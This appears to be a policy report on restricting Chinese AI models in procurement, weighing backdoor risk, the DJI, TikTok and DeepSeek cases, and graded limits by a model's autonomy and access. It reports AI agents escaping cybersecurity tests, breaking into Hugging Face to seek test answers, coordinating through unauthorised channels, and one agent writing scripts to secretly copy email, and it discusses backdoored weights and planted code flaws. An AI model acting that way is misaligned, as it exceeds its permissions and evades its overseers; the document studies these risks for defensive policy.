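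An owner can influence a model too. Uren compared DeepSeek's deference to Beijing with Grok's flattery of Musk. Grok had insisted that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Uren argued that imposing an ideology on a model has unexpected effects, and he wondered how far to trust Grok's answers on matters that affect Musk's interests. His evidence is a couple of absurd answers, far less than CrowdStrike collected on DeepSeek. The flattery was also obvious, so it is not an example of hidden behaviour. Someone could test for hidden influence by asking Grok to write the same program many times for Tesla and for a rival carmaker, then comparing the flaws.

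### What other governments can demand

Countries other than China can also compel companies. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would weaken the security of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused and argued its case publicly, and the FBI dropped the demand after finding another way to unlock the phone. In early 2025, according to press reports, Britain secretly ordered Apple to give it access to customers' encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering the strongest form of that encryption to British customers.

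Intelligence agencies have also worked through companies they controlled. For years the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and sold rigged devices to more than 100 countries, as the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020. This is better evidence of state sabotage through a product than any of the Chinese cases described earlier. The company's origin also gave buyers false assurance, because Swiss neutrality helped make it look trustworthy.

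How much these powers add to q depends on the buyer. An American federal agency has little to fear from a backdoor ordered by Washington, but a foreign ministry in Paris or Delhi might have much to fear. Apple's resistance suggests that an American order to sabotage a product would be less likely to succeed than a Chinese one, because the company could fight it in court. But the Crypto AG operation needed no order, because the agencies owned the company. Beijing makes its own accusations. In July 2026 it called Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, a security backdoor, according to *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026).

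### American agents that entered real systems

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test answers. According to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, they had exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and worked together through unauthorised channels. Anthropic then identified three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during cybersecurity tests. TechRadar distinguishes cases in which models broke through their isolation from those in which testers told the models they were in a simulation but had accidentally left a route to the internet open.

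These incidents disprove any claim that domestic origin guarantees safe behaviour, but they are not evidence of sabotage. OpenAI called its agents' actions an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the tests, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In that account, nobody trained the agents to attack Hugging Face when a secret trigger appeared. A buyer who counts such failures in q should also count them in p, because Chinese models can fail in similar ways. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, though Ding and Anderson report that it did not try to breach other companies' websites.

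An accident can look much like sabotage to an outsider. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote them after its context, the text it was working from, was reset, and it never ran them. OpenAI was uncertain of the cause but thought it might be training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. If a Chinese model had written the same scripts on a ministry's computer, many people would have called them proof of a backdoor.

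### When relaxed checks cancel the benefit

False assurance does harm if it leads people to check domestic models less carefully. Suppose an agency runs many AI systems, half on foreign models with a 0.001 risk of a hidden fault and half on domestic models with a 0.0004 risk. The average risk is 0.0007, and checks that catch half of the hidden faults reduce it to 0.00035.

The agency then excludes the foreign models, which lowers the average to 0.0004. If its checks still catch half of the faults, the remaining risk is 0.0002. But if the staff relax and catch only a tenth, it is 0.00036, slightly more than before the ban.

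Checks have to get much worse to produce this result. In the example, the agency is better off with the ban as long as its checks catch more than 12.5% of faults. If the domestic risk were 0.0001 instead of 0.0004, the agency could abolish its checks and still be safer than before the ban.

The danger also depends on how good the checks were before the ban. The table shows undetected faults per million systems, using the original risks. In the last column, the checks lose four-fifths of their power to detect faults after the ban, as in the fall from a half to a tenth.

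| Faults caught before the ban | Before the ban | After, same checks | After, relaxed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 40 | 328 |
| 50% | 350 | 200 | 360 |
| 10% | 630 | 360 | 392 |

An agency with excellent checks ends up with nearly five times as many undetected faults if it relaxes them, while an agency with poor checks still benefits from the ban even if it does the same. Tests for a backdoor that a state has carefully prepared may be no more effective than the checks in the bottom row, so neglecting them does little harm. Neglecting code review and monitoring could do much more harm, because they also catch accidental faults and clumsy sabotage.

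### Do people relax their checks?

The most direct evidence would be a record of how thoroughly an agency examined domestic models before and after it banned foreign ones. In one American example, domestic models receive more scrutiny than foreign ones. Leading American laboratories take part in government testing under the administration's voluntary safety framework of August 2026, while Chinese open-weight models do not undergo it. However, these safety tests do not necessarily look for backdoors, and they do not show how a procurement office treats American products.

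Psychologists have found that people searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of them, and when only 1% did, they missed 30%. Excluding riskier suppliers makes faults rarer among the rest, so reviewers might become less alert. But a reviewer who almost never finds a fault would hardly notice a fall from 7 faults in 10,000 to 4, and reduced alertness would not affect automated scanners.

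Trust in a safeguard can make people less watchful. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999 that students monitoring a simulated flight without help noticed 97% of important events. Students with a computer aid that was usually right noticed 59% of the events it failed to flag. An origin rule gives no alerts about individual faults, so it might influence reviewers less than that aid influenced the students.

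American travellers with PreCheck clearance go through lighter airport screening because the government considers them low-risk. In 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security described a case in which a screening officer recognised a PreCheck traveller as a convicted felon who had belonged to a domestic terrorist group. A supervisor told the officer to let the traveller through. The clearance had outweighed what the officer knew about the person, and critics of origin rules fear that a model's domestic origin could outweigh evidence about the model in the same way. One case does not show how often this happens, though, and lighter checks on low-risk travellers can be sensible if they free staff to examine others.

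The American telephone industry is a closer parallel. Congress paid companies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, yet by the end of 2024 officials had found that a Chinese state hacking group, Salt Typhoon, had entered at least nine American telecommunications companies. In November 2025 the Federal Communications Commission withdrew cybersecurity rules for the industry. Uren took this and the securities regulator's decision to drop its case against SolarWinds as a message not to worry about cyber risk. The removal of Chinese equipment may have made officials complacent, but a general dislike of regulation would explain their decisions just as well.

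Together, these cases make it plausible that domestic models would face weaker checks, but they don't show how large the effect would be in AI procurement. A buyer should at least not assume that someone else has examined a domestic model. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain planted flaws, but adds that the United States is well behind many other countries in cybersecurity regulation and mandatory standards.

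### Keeping the checks after a ban

An agency can exclude foreign models and examine domestic ones just as strictly as before. In the example, this cuts the remaining risk from 0.00035 to 0.0002. False assurance is therefore an objection to careless use of an origin rule, not to the rule itself. A ban can also give testers more time to examine domestic models, including those built on Chinese weights.

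The pressure to save time and money continues after the ban, so good intentions may not be enough to keep the checks strict. The rule could require the same tests and monitoring for every model the agency accepts. Hu and colleagues also recommend screening an agent's actions before they take effect.

The agency could also measure whether its staff are becoming less careful. Airports insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. The agency could similarly add models with known backdoors to those its reviewers examine in an isolated test system, and label the added models as domestic. If the reviewers caught half of them before a ban and a tenth afterwards, the agency would know that its staff were trusting the label.

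## The evidence behind the restrictions on DJI, TikTok and DeepSeek

Strict checks on every model limit the harm a ban can do, but they don't show that it was justified. The United States has restricted DJI's drones, TikTok and DeepSeek without publishing proof that the Chinese government used any of them against Americans. Officials mostly pointed to what that government could make each company do. Their best arguments were about the data a product collects and the updates its maker controls, and neither applies to a model that a buyer runs offline.

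### What testers found in DJI's drones

Critics of DJI, a private company in Shenzhen, feared that its drones would send images and flight records to China. In August 2017 the Los Angeles office of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement wrote, with "moderate confidence", that DJI was giving the Chinese government data on American infrastructure and policing. The office relied on an unnamed source in the drone industry. DJI denied the claim, and no supporting data has become public.

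Several testers then looked for such transfers. Kivu, a consultancy that DJI hired, reported in 2018 that users could control whether their drones sent data to the company. Idaho National Laboratory tested a special government edition of DJI's drones for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2019 and found no leaks. In 2020 Booz Allen, which six years later recommended banning Chinese AI models from government, tested three DJI drones for an American drone company and found no evidence that they sent data to DJI or China.

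More worryingly, two other security firms, Synacktiv and GRIMM, reported the same year that DJI's Android app could fetch and install new code from DJI's servers without going through Google's app store. Neither firm caught DJI misusing this ability, and DJI said it was there to replace tampered apps that evaded its safety limits. But such a channel, like Kaspersky's updates, lets a company change its software at any time, so a clean audit can quickly go out of date.

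### The Pentagon's case against DJI

The Pentagon made a different accusation in October 2022, when it put DJI on its list of "Chinese military companies". Being listed bars a company from contracts with the Pentagon and DHS. DJI sued two years later. The table shows the grounds for DJI's January 2025 listing and how two courts treated them.

| The Pentagon's ground | Public evidence | District court, September 2025 | Appeals court, August 2026 |
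|---|---|---|---|
| DJI receives state aid through a military planning body | A state technology award that brings subsidies and tax breaks | Accepted | Accepted |
| DJI contributes to China's defence industry | None from the Pentagon, which redacted its reasoning | Accepted, because drones have military uses | Sent back |
| The Communist Party indirectly owns DJI | A state fund's stake of unknown size | Rejected | No ruling |
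| DJI is affiliated with the industry ministry | An employee's past project and DJI's help with a safety standard | Rejected | No ruling |
| DJI is linked to a zone for joint civilian and military industry | A 2019 plan to build a centre in Xi'an | Rejected | No ruling |

Some of the rejected evidence was very weak. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that the Pentagon had implied DJI's new headquarters was in the Xi'an zone, when it is in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 miles away. DJI had admitted renting an office in a Xi'an zone, but the court could not use the admission because it was judging whether the Pentagon's own record supported the finding, not whether the finding was true.

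The accepted evidence doesn't establish much about DJI either. A Chinese planning agency had recognised the company as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers". DJI says the group includes makers of dishwashers and sausages. The Pentagon inferred from a news article that DJI was receiving the subsidies that come with the award. Writing for the appeals court in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) considered that inference reasonable.

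So little evidence was enough because courts require only "substantial evidence" for such a finding, meaning what "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate". The judges do not have to think the finding is probably right. Garcia called the threshold "not high" and the review highly deferential to the agency. The appeals court also held that the Pentagon owed DJI no advance notice, because the listing had not largely shut DJI out of its business, where it remained the market leader.

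The standard still requires a reason, and the Pentagon had blacked out all but the heading of its section on DJI's contribution to the defence industry. The district court relied on evidence from elsewhere in the record instead. The appeals court ruled that judges cannot supply a reason that an agency may never have had, and told the district court to reconsider. The district court can now read the classified version, and may decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it.

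Congress has since required the Department of Defense to publish a justification for each company on the list. In its new entry for DJI, the Department of Defense (2026) revives the claims about the ministry and the zone, under legal definitions that Congress broadened in 2024. It also cites an affiliation with the People's Armed Police and a "Single Champion" award. The appeals court said it was unclear whether the facts supported the new reasons or whether those reasons would be sufficient on their own.

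These grounds all concern DJI's relations with the Chinese state rather than what its drones do with their data. The listing may be a good reason not to give DJI defence money, but it is only indirect evidence that a DJI product is unsafe, just as a military contract would be only indirect evidence that an AI developer's model is unsafe.

### The audit that Congress ordered

In December 2024 Congress gave the national security agencies a year to decide whether DJI's equipment posed an unacceptable risk. If they did not finish the review by 23 December 2025, new DJI products would be banned automatically, according to DroneXL (2025). DJI repeatedly asked for the review to begin, but no agency published a technical audit of its products before the deadline.

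On 22 December, a day early, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) went much further and stopped approving new drones and important drone parts from every foreign country, after a group of executive-branch agencies concluded that these products posed unacceptable risks. Since a drone needs the FCC's approval for its radio, this closed the American market to new foreign models, though people could keep buying and flying those already approved. DJI objected that the government had not released the information behind the decision. In February 2026 it challenged the FCC in a federal appeals court, arguing that the commission had exceeded its authority and denied the company due process.

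The FCC's rule on foreign drones also covers French and Swiss models, so fear of the Chinese government cannot explain it. The agencies cited spying and attacks, and any foreign supplier could be compromised. But in January 2026 the FCC temporarily exempted drones with enough American content, as well as models the Pentagon had already approved. The exemption for American content looks more like support for American manufacturers than an estimate of risk, since a drone's share of American parts is poor evidence of whether its software is safe.

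### TikTok and the weight of a prediction

In TikTok's case, the courts had to consider free speech as well as security. A law Congress passed in April 2024 barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. It named TikTok and let the president add other large apps controlled by a foreign adversary.

The government alleged that Beijing could demand the data TikTok collected on about 170 million Americans and could secretly make the app promote or bury particular views. In 2022 ByteDance admitted that employees had improperly obtained American journalists' data, but they had done so for the company's own purposes, to find the source of leaks. The government told the court that it had no specific intelligence that Beijing had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw.

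The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024 on both grounds. It assumed that the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to restrict speech no more than necessary. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it the following month, but relied only on the concern about data collection and applied an intermediate test.

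The government could defend restrictions on TikTok more easily by citing data collection than by citing manipulation. A rule about who holds Americans' locations and contacts does not depend on anyone's opinions, whereas a rule meant to stop a foreign owner from promoting certain views comes close to regulating the views themselves. The data argument also required less prediction, because TikTok already held the data and the government had only to show that Beijing might demand it. To argue from manipulation, the government had to predict that Beijing would order it, that TikTok would comply and that users would not notice.

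TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the app for espionage and had better ways to spy. The justices replied that courts owe Congress substantial deference when it forecasts a national security threat, and that Congress does not need certainty. The government had also filed classified evidence, but both courts said they had based their decisions on the public record. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this, because TikTok could not have answered evidence it was not allowed to see.

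After the Court deferred to this forecast of danger, President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and TikTok served Americans for another year before the sale in January 2026. The delay is hard to reconcile with an urgent threat, though it does not prove that there was no danger. The new American-led company controls user data, but it licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it. The sale therefore addresses the fear about data better than the fear about manipulation. ByteDance also kept the advertising and shopping businesses.

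### The grounds of the DeepSeek order

DHS issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 under a 2018 law on federal supply chains. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the copy in the Federal Register gives a release date of 24 July 2026. That matches most press accounts, but CyberScoop gives 26 June.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) grew out of the government's removal of Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2017. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains the procedure. A council of agencies investigates a supplier and sends an unpublished recommendation to the officials responsible for civilian, defence and intelligence systems. The supplier has 30 days to respond and can later appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The law does not restrict suppliers by national origin, and the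 first company to receive an order under it was Swiss. It defines the danger as a risk that someone "may" sabotage a product or extract data through it, so officials do not have to find that anyone has done so.

DHS cited "multiple threat vectors" as its reason for acting against DeepSeek. It wrote that the company keeps its servers in China, where officials have wide access to private firms' systems, and that its service collects personal information and may track users' devices. Prompts from federal staff could reach China and provide useful intelligence. DHS also cited serious flaws that the security firm NowSecure had found in DeepSeek's iPhone app, and added that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that DHS also warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful answers.

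DHS's reasons for restricting DeepSeek combine what the company does with what it could be compelled to do. DHS cited DeepSeek's privacy policy, which describes the data the service collects. Any claim that Chinese officials would read that data is a prediction. DHS did not cite the allegation that DeepSeek copied American models, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published only in September.

### Do the grounds support the order's scope?

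The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", whether the vendor sends queries to DeepSeek's servers or runs the weights itself. DHS's grounds apply very differently to these two cases.

| Ground | DeepSeek's own app | Vendor's product using DeepSeek's servers | Vendor's product running the weights itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese officials' access to servers | Yes | Yes | No |
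| Collection of account and device data | Yes | Partly, since the vendor holds the account | No |
| Prompts sent to China | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flaws in the iPhone app | Yes | No | No |
| Malware or flaws in the model | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Inaccurate or biased answers | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Only the last two grounds appear in the right-hand column, and DHS gave the least support for them. According to Bot Mutiny, the research that DHS cited alongside its warning about the models concerned the iPhone app. A buyer can't learn anything about the weights from an app's flaws. The word "malware" fits ordinary program code packaged with a model, but not a backdoor in the weights. Every language model gives some inaccurate and biased answers, and an agency can test for them in its own work.

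Better evidence was available from CAISI, which found in 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack. The weakness is in the weights, so self-hosted copies have it too. The finding would therefore have supported removing some self-hosted products, particularly agents that read outside email, but not a tool that can only sort public documents.

DHS could defend the wide scope as easier to enforce, because an agency often can't see whether a vendor runs the weights itself, and the vendor could switch to DeepSeek's servers in a later update. But the agency could require the vendor to disclose its arrangement and block connections to China, which would deal with most of the dangers DHS listed. The order allows for something like this, since an agency seeking an exception can propose other ways to reduce the risk.

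The timing made exceptions hard to use. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to apply. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public, so a vendor who first read the order in October was too late to ask its government customer to apply. Contractors still had to act, and in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), the law firm Wiley advises many of them to check what they and their subcontractors have supplied or used on civilian contracts, and to report any DeepSeek product within three business days of finding it.

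The wording doesn't make clear what to look for. "Developed using DeepSeek implementations" clearly covers a chatbot that runs R1. It might also cover a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, or an ordinary program that an engineer wrote with DeepSeek's help. That program would contain no part of the model, though it could contain a flaw that the model introduced. DHS's order also requires agencies to remove third-party products, but its separate clause on purchases doesn't mention them. Read literally, the order lets an agency buy a product that it would then have to remove, which DHS almost certainly didn't intend.

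The parallel orders for defence and intelligence systems give outsiders even less to assess, because neither explains why the government is excluding DeepSeek, according to Crowell & Moring. Their definitions are also narrower than the civilian order's, although a backdoor could do the most damage on defence networks. Other security rules may already keep such products off those networks. If they don't, the government has applied its broadest restriction to systems where a backdoor could do less damage.

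Singling out DeepSeek is also hard to justify on the stated grounds. Alibaba and Moonshot are subject to the same Chinese laws, and CyberScoop noted that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American models. Courts would probably still allow it. When DJI complained that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen and Nissan, which DJI said held the same technology award, the appeals court answered that an agency need not investigate every similar company before listing one. That rule is sensible for courts, but a buyer should not infer that Alibaba's Qwen is safer than DeepSeek because DHS has not excluded it.

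### Why defenders of preventive bans reject a demand for past harm

Defenders of these restrictions reply that a government that waits for proof may get it too late. A state with secret access to American systems would have good reason to leave it unused until a crisis. American officials say Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon have done this in power, water and transport networks. If so, years without an attack are weak evidence that no access exists.

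Supporters of the restrictions also argue that a ban is not a punishment, so the government does not have to prove guilt. After Congress barred Kaspersky's software from federal systems, the company argued that the ban was a punishment, but it lost in 2018. The appeals court held that Congress could act to prevent a threat without establishing that the company had done anything wrong. The arithmetic supports this view when the stakes are high. A ministry that has a safe substitute, and stands to gain $0.5m from a model but lose $1bn from sabotage, should reject the model if the chance of sabotage exceeds one in 2,000. If the ministry demanded proof, it would not reject the model until that chance was close to 100%.

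This answers the demand for proof, but officials still need evidence for their estimate, even if it is only a one in 2,000 chance. The argument from secrecy can also justify almost any restriction. If finding a backdoor is grounds for a ban, and finding none is taken to mean only that a saboteur is waiting to act, no result could count in a supplier's favour. A French ministry could use the same reasoning to exclude every American cloud company.

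A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when any harm would have been easier to detect. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a drone secretly sends data to China. If four independent tests find nothing, and each had a 50% chance of catching the transfer, the estimated risk falls to about 1.5%. If the official starts with the same suspicion of a backdoor in an AI model, but each of the four tests had only a 5% chance of catching it, the estimate falls only to about 17%. People who defend preventive restrictions therefore have a stronger case for dismissing the lack of proven harm with AI models than with drones, although the official would first need a reason for the 20% estimate.

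When a court defers to Congress or the Pentagon, it is deciding who should predict the security risk, often because judges know less about espionage. The law firm White & Case notes that companies must overcome strong deference to win such cases, so their defeats are weak evidence that the predictions were right.

### What carries over to weights run offline

The TikTok case was decided on the concern that Beijing could demand user data from the company. That concern does not apply when a buyer runs a DeepSeek model on an isolated machine, because DeepSeek receives no data. The worry that DJI could change its app remotely does not carry over either, because DeepSeek cannot change a file on the buyer's disk.

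The government has already run into this problem with an American company, Anthropic. When the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, its assessment relied on the claim that the company had backdoor access to its models after they were installed in national security systems. The government retreated from that claim in court, and it became undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. An agency worried about a supplier's continuing control should first establish that this control exists.

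The fear of a backdoor planted before the download still applies to a model run offline. The concern about political slant does too, though it resembles the content-manipulation argument that the Supreme Court chose not to rely on in the TikTok case. A model counts as offline only if the whole system is, because an agent with internet access could send out data itself.

The government has wide freedom to choose its own software, and the DeepSeek order does not stop anyone from running the model at home. But if Congress tried to ban private use of Chinese weights, the ban might face a free-speech challenge like TikTok's. The justices stressed that their ruling in that case was narrow and depended on TikTok's scale, its exposure to Chinese control and the sensitive data it collected. The government could not use the argument about data for weights run offline, so it would have to defend its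 prediction about hidden behaviour, for which there is much less public evidence.

DHS does not face that challenge. However, ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that the secretary must review the order within a year and annually after that. At the first review, DHS could make a separate finding about the weights and publish whatever evidence it can. If it has no such evidence, it could limit the removal of third-party products to those that send data to DeepSeek.

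## Matching restrictions to a model's autonomy and access

The DHS order applies equally to a DeepSeek-based tool that sorts public documents and one that manages an agency's network, although a backdoor in the second could do far more damage. The potential loss, L, differs even if both tools use the same weights, so a buyer can reasonably accept a model for one job and refuse it for another, provided the buyer can keep the two jobs separate.

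### What makes a use dangerous

L depends partly on access, meaning the data a model can read, the passwords and other credentials it holds, and the networks it can reach. It also depends on autonomy, meaning what the model may do without a person's approval. A model that reads hospital records and shows its answers to a doctor can mislead the doctor. If it can also send email, it can leak the records, and if it can change prescriptions without approval, it can injure a patient.

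Checking the output lowers L only if the checker can recognise the harm in time to stop it. Wide use of a model raises L for the whole country, since one trigger could affect every system that uses it.

The grid below shows how much a model's Chinese origin should count for a buyer outside China. It assumes the buyer runs the weights itself.

| What the model may do | Public or disposable data, no credentials | Private data, or code for working systems | Critical systems |
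|---|---|---|---|
| Write text for people to read | Summarising public text: nothing | Summarising customer complaints: added safeguards | Explaining alarms to a control-room operator: added safeguards |
| Propose changes for approval | Suggesting corrections to a public encyclopaedia: nothing | Writing code that engineers review: added safeguards | Proposing new settings for a power station: exclude |
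| Act alone | Offline research on an isolated machine: nothing | Issuing refunds: added safeguards | Agent with credentials in critical infrastructure: exclude |

A rough calculation illustrates how much the cells differ. Suppose the risk of relevant hidden behaviour is 0.001 in the Chinese model and 0.0004 in the substitute. By the earlier payoff formula, the Chinese model is then worth using if its advantage exceeds 0.0006 times the loss, L. The losses below are invented.

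An agent doing offline research can act freely and still belong in the safest column, because it can damage little except the experiment. If losing the experiment cost $100,000, the Chinese model would need to be worth only $60 more than its substitute to justify using it. The agent could still produce false results or escape from its machine, but OpenAI's agents showed that researchers risk an escape with American models too.

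A model that summarises public text can mislead its readers. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. An Estonian newspaper could find such distortions by asking the model about Baltic history, so it would not need to judge the model by its developer's country. Hidden instructions in a web page could also corrupt a summary, but they could not make the model leak a password that the model does not have.

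Code needs more care, because a flaw can stay in a product for years. With $100m at stake, the threshold is $60,000, or $30,000 if review prevents half the loss. A company that saves $200,000 by using Kimi would still come out ahead. It could also stop the model from merging its own code, have a model from another developer look for flaws, and leave the customer's name out of prompts. CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote worse code for some customers, which is a good reason to leave out the name. Doing so would also keep some triggers from reaching the model, but file names and comments can still reveal who the customer is.

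An agent with credentials in a power grid could cause a blackout before anyone read its log. With $5bn at stake, the Chinese model would have to be worth $3m more than its substitute. Limiting the agent's commands would lower L, but wouldn't stop a damaging command that looked routine. Origin is a good reason to exclude the model from this use, since the loss would be very large and the likely saboteur is a state that can defeat the tests. A hostile state also has more reason to attack a power grid than a newspaper, so the real thresholds for the two uses are probably even further apart than these estimates.

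### Where current proposals draw the line

According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the House committees' proposed ban covers federal information systems and work on federal contracts, but in critical infrastructure it covers only sensitive functions. The committees would also bar organisations from buying the models with federal cybersecurity grants, Yeni Şafak reported. Other businesses could keep using them. Congress has not enacted these recommendations.

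The committees' line within infrastructure is close to the grid because it depends on what the model does. Depending on how regulators defined "sensitive", a water company could use Qwen to draft leaflets but not to control pumps. The line around government depends on the customer instead. Read literally, it would stop a contractor from using Qwen to polish a progress report on a federal contract. This line is easier to enforce because officials need not examine each task. But in a July letter that the House Homeland Security Committee published, the chairmen called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications".

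Just Security's article proposes gathering evidence before restricting any models. CAISI would test Chinese models regularly, and the article estimates that $60m a year would give it enough capacity. NIST would develop voluntary standards, which agencies could later write into contracts, as they did with its guidance on protecting sensitive unclassified information. The Commerce Department could then restrict particular models, developers and uses under its powers over foreign technology. It has used those powers against one company, Kaspersky, and against a category of products, Chinese connected vehicles. The vehicle rule is the better precedent for a graded scheme, because a rule about a category can specify which uses it covers.

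The article overstates what testers can measure by including backdoors. A standard could set a pass mark for resistance to hijacking, but one for backdoors would give little assurance as long as a prepared attacker can evade a scanner completely.

In War on the Rocks, Fedasiuk distinguishes uses of AI models mainly by where the data goes. He suggests that regulators could make AI providers disclose where they process and store user data. Under his proposals, federal contractors and others who handle sensitive government information could not use models that process data on servers in an adversary country or accessible to one, and American cloud companies could distribute only models that met minimum safety scores. The contractor rule would stop leaks through DeepSeek's own service, but a contractor could still run DeepSeek's weights, and any backdoor in them, on its own servers. Fedasiuk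 accepts that no certificate can guarantee a model has no backdoor, and he aims to make poisoning difficult enough to deter casual attackers.

### DoorDash's safeguards

DoorDash told the House committees that it treats "model inputs, outputs, and proposed actions as untrusted", according to Uren. It also checks model files against cryptographic hashes, permits only secure file formats and uses overlapping guardrails.

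These precautions address different dangers. A hash, or digital fingerprint, shows whether anyone has altered a file since its release, but not whether the developer sabotaged it beforehand. Secure formats matter because some older ones can run program code when an engineer loads the model. Fedasiuk reports that by April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, though a suspicious file is not necessarily malicious. Neither hashes nor secure formats would stop a backdoor in the weights, but treating the model's output and proposed actions as untrusted could, if the guardrails detected the harm.

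DoorDash also divides work between models. According to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*, co-founder Andy Fang wrote in July that the company's AI code reviewer sends simpler tasks to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder ones to Anthropic's Fable 5. DoorDash said that in its own tests this pair outperformed its existing combination of Anthropic models and cost less.

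However, how hard a code change is to review is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. A one-line change to a login page is easy to review but could let an intruder in. Engineers also rely on the reviewer to catch flaws in other code, so a backdoor that made Kimi approve certain flaws would weaken that safeguard. DoorDash may have further checks that would catch those flaws, but a company copying its arrangement should make sure it has such checks too.

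### Core and edge in European 5G networks

European governments have already tried to restrict a Chinese supplier in one part of a system and allow it in another. A mobile network has a core of central computers that identify customers and route their traffic, and an edge that consists mainly of the radio equipment that connects to phones. In January 2020 Britain barred Huawei from the core and from sites near nuclear plants and military bases, and capped its share of the radio network at 35%. The European Union's 5G "toolbox", published the same week, recommended keeping high-risk suppliers out of the most sensitive parts of networks.

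Australia had rejected this division in 2018. Mike Burgess, then head of its signals intelligence agency, argued that the distinction between core and edge disappears in 5G because sensitive functions move outwards to equipment nearer the customer. A threat anywhere in the network would then threaten all of it. British officials replied that a core function remains one wherever an operator runs it, so a rule could apply to the function rather than the location.

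Britain abandoned its compromise six months later because of American sanctions on Huawei, so the reversal is poor evidence that the technical boundary had failed. Germany is a better test. In 2024 its operators agreed to remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from their core networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the two companies' management software in the radio and transport networks by the end of 2029. The 2029 commitment implies that the edge contained sensitive functions too.

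Enforcement was also uneven. By June 2023, only ten of the EU's 27 member states had used their powers to restrict high-risk suppliers, and in January 2026 the European Commission proposed making the restrictions compulsory.

The British reply to Burgess suits AI, because a tier can be based on a model's permissions rather than the name of the product or department. But permissions are much easier to change than a telephone network. An engineer can give a summarising tool access to a payment system in an afternoon.

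### Drift, missed flaws and the cost of sorting

Suppose a company approves Qwen to summarise complaints. One manager later lets it look up bookings, another lets it issue refunds of up to $50, and within a year it can refund any amount, although nobody ever decided to give a Chinese model control of the company's money. The company could prevent this with software that issues credentials for each level of access only to model files approved for that level, so that each new permission requires a new decision.

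A model's output can pass to other organisations even when the model's permissions stay the same. Just Security's article points out that code a start-up writes today may end up with a defence contractor tomorrow. Limits on the start-up's model cannot prevent that, so the contractor has to examine the code when taking it over.

Human review also protects less than one might expect. Suppose a backdoored model puts a subtle flaw in each of 20 files, and reviewers have an independent 30% chance of spotting each one. They will almost certainly find at least one, since the chance of missing all 20 is 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%, but on average they will miss 14. Review protects the company only if finding one flaw leads it to investigate the model and recheck everything the model wrote. If engineers only fix the flaws they find, most of the sabotage remains. A careful saboteur would plant only one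 flaw, which reviewers would have a 70% chance of missing.

Sorting uses into tiers also costs money. If a company has 200 uses and spends $2,000 assessing each, it pays $400,000. If Chinese models would save it $3,000 on each of 150 low-risk uses, sorting leaves it $50,000 better off than excluding them everywhere. If the saving is only $2,000 per use, it loses $100,000. A small company may therefore sensibly exclude Chinese models everywhere, even if it doesn't believe they are dangerous in every use.

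### The AI bill of materials

A buyer cannot apply any tier to a Chinese model it does not know it is using. Cursor and its competitor Windsurf have integrated models from Zhipu, according to Just Security's article, so a customer might receive code from a Chinese model through an American product. Smalley reports that the House committees recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and components in a system, and a standard for establishing where models come from.

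To be useful, the list would have to name the original base model, everyone who trained it further, the fingerprint of the current file and the place where it runs. If it named only the latest developer, an NVIDIA model that started from Qwen would appear to be simply American. The vendor would also have to update the list whenever it changed models and include every model that might receive a task. For DoorDash, that would mean listing both models, since both receive tasks.

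Even an accurate list might omit a model whose answers the developer used for training, or one that wrote part of the product's ordinary code. A dishonest vendor could also leave out a Chinese base model. Investigators with access to the weights can often tell which model a product was built from, but a customer that only sends queries to the vendor's servers has little chance of doing so.

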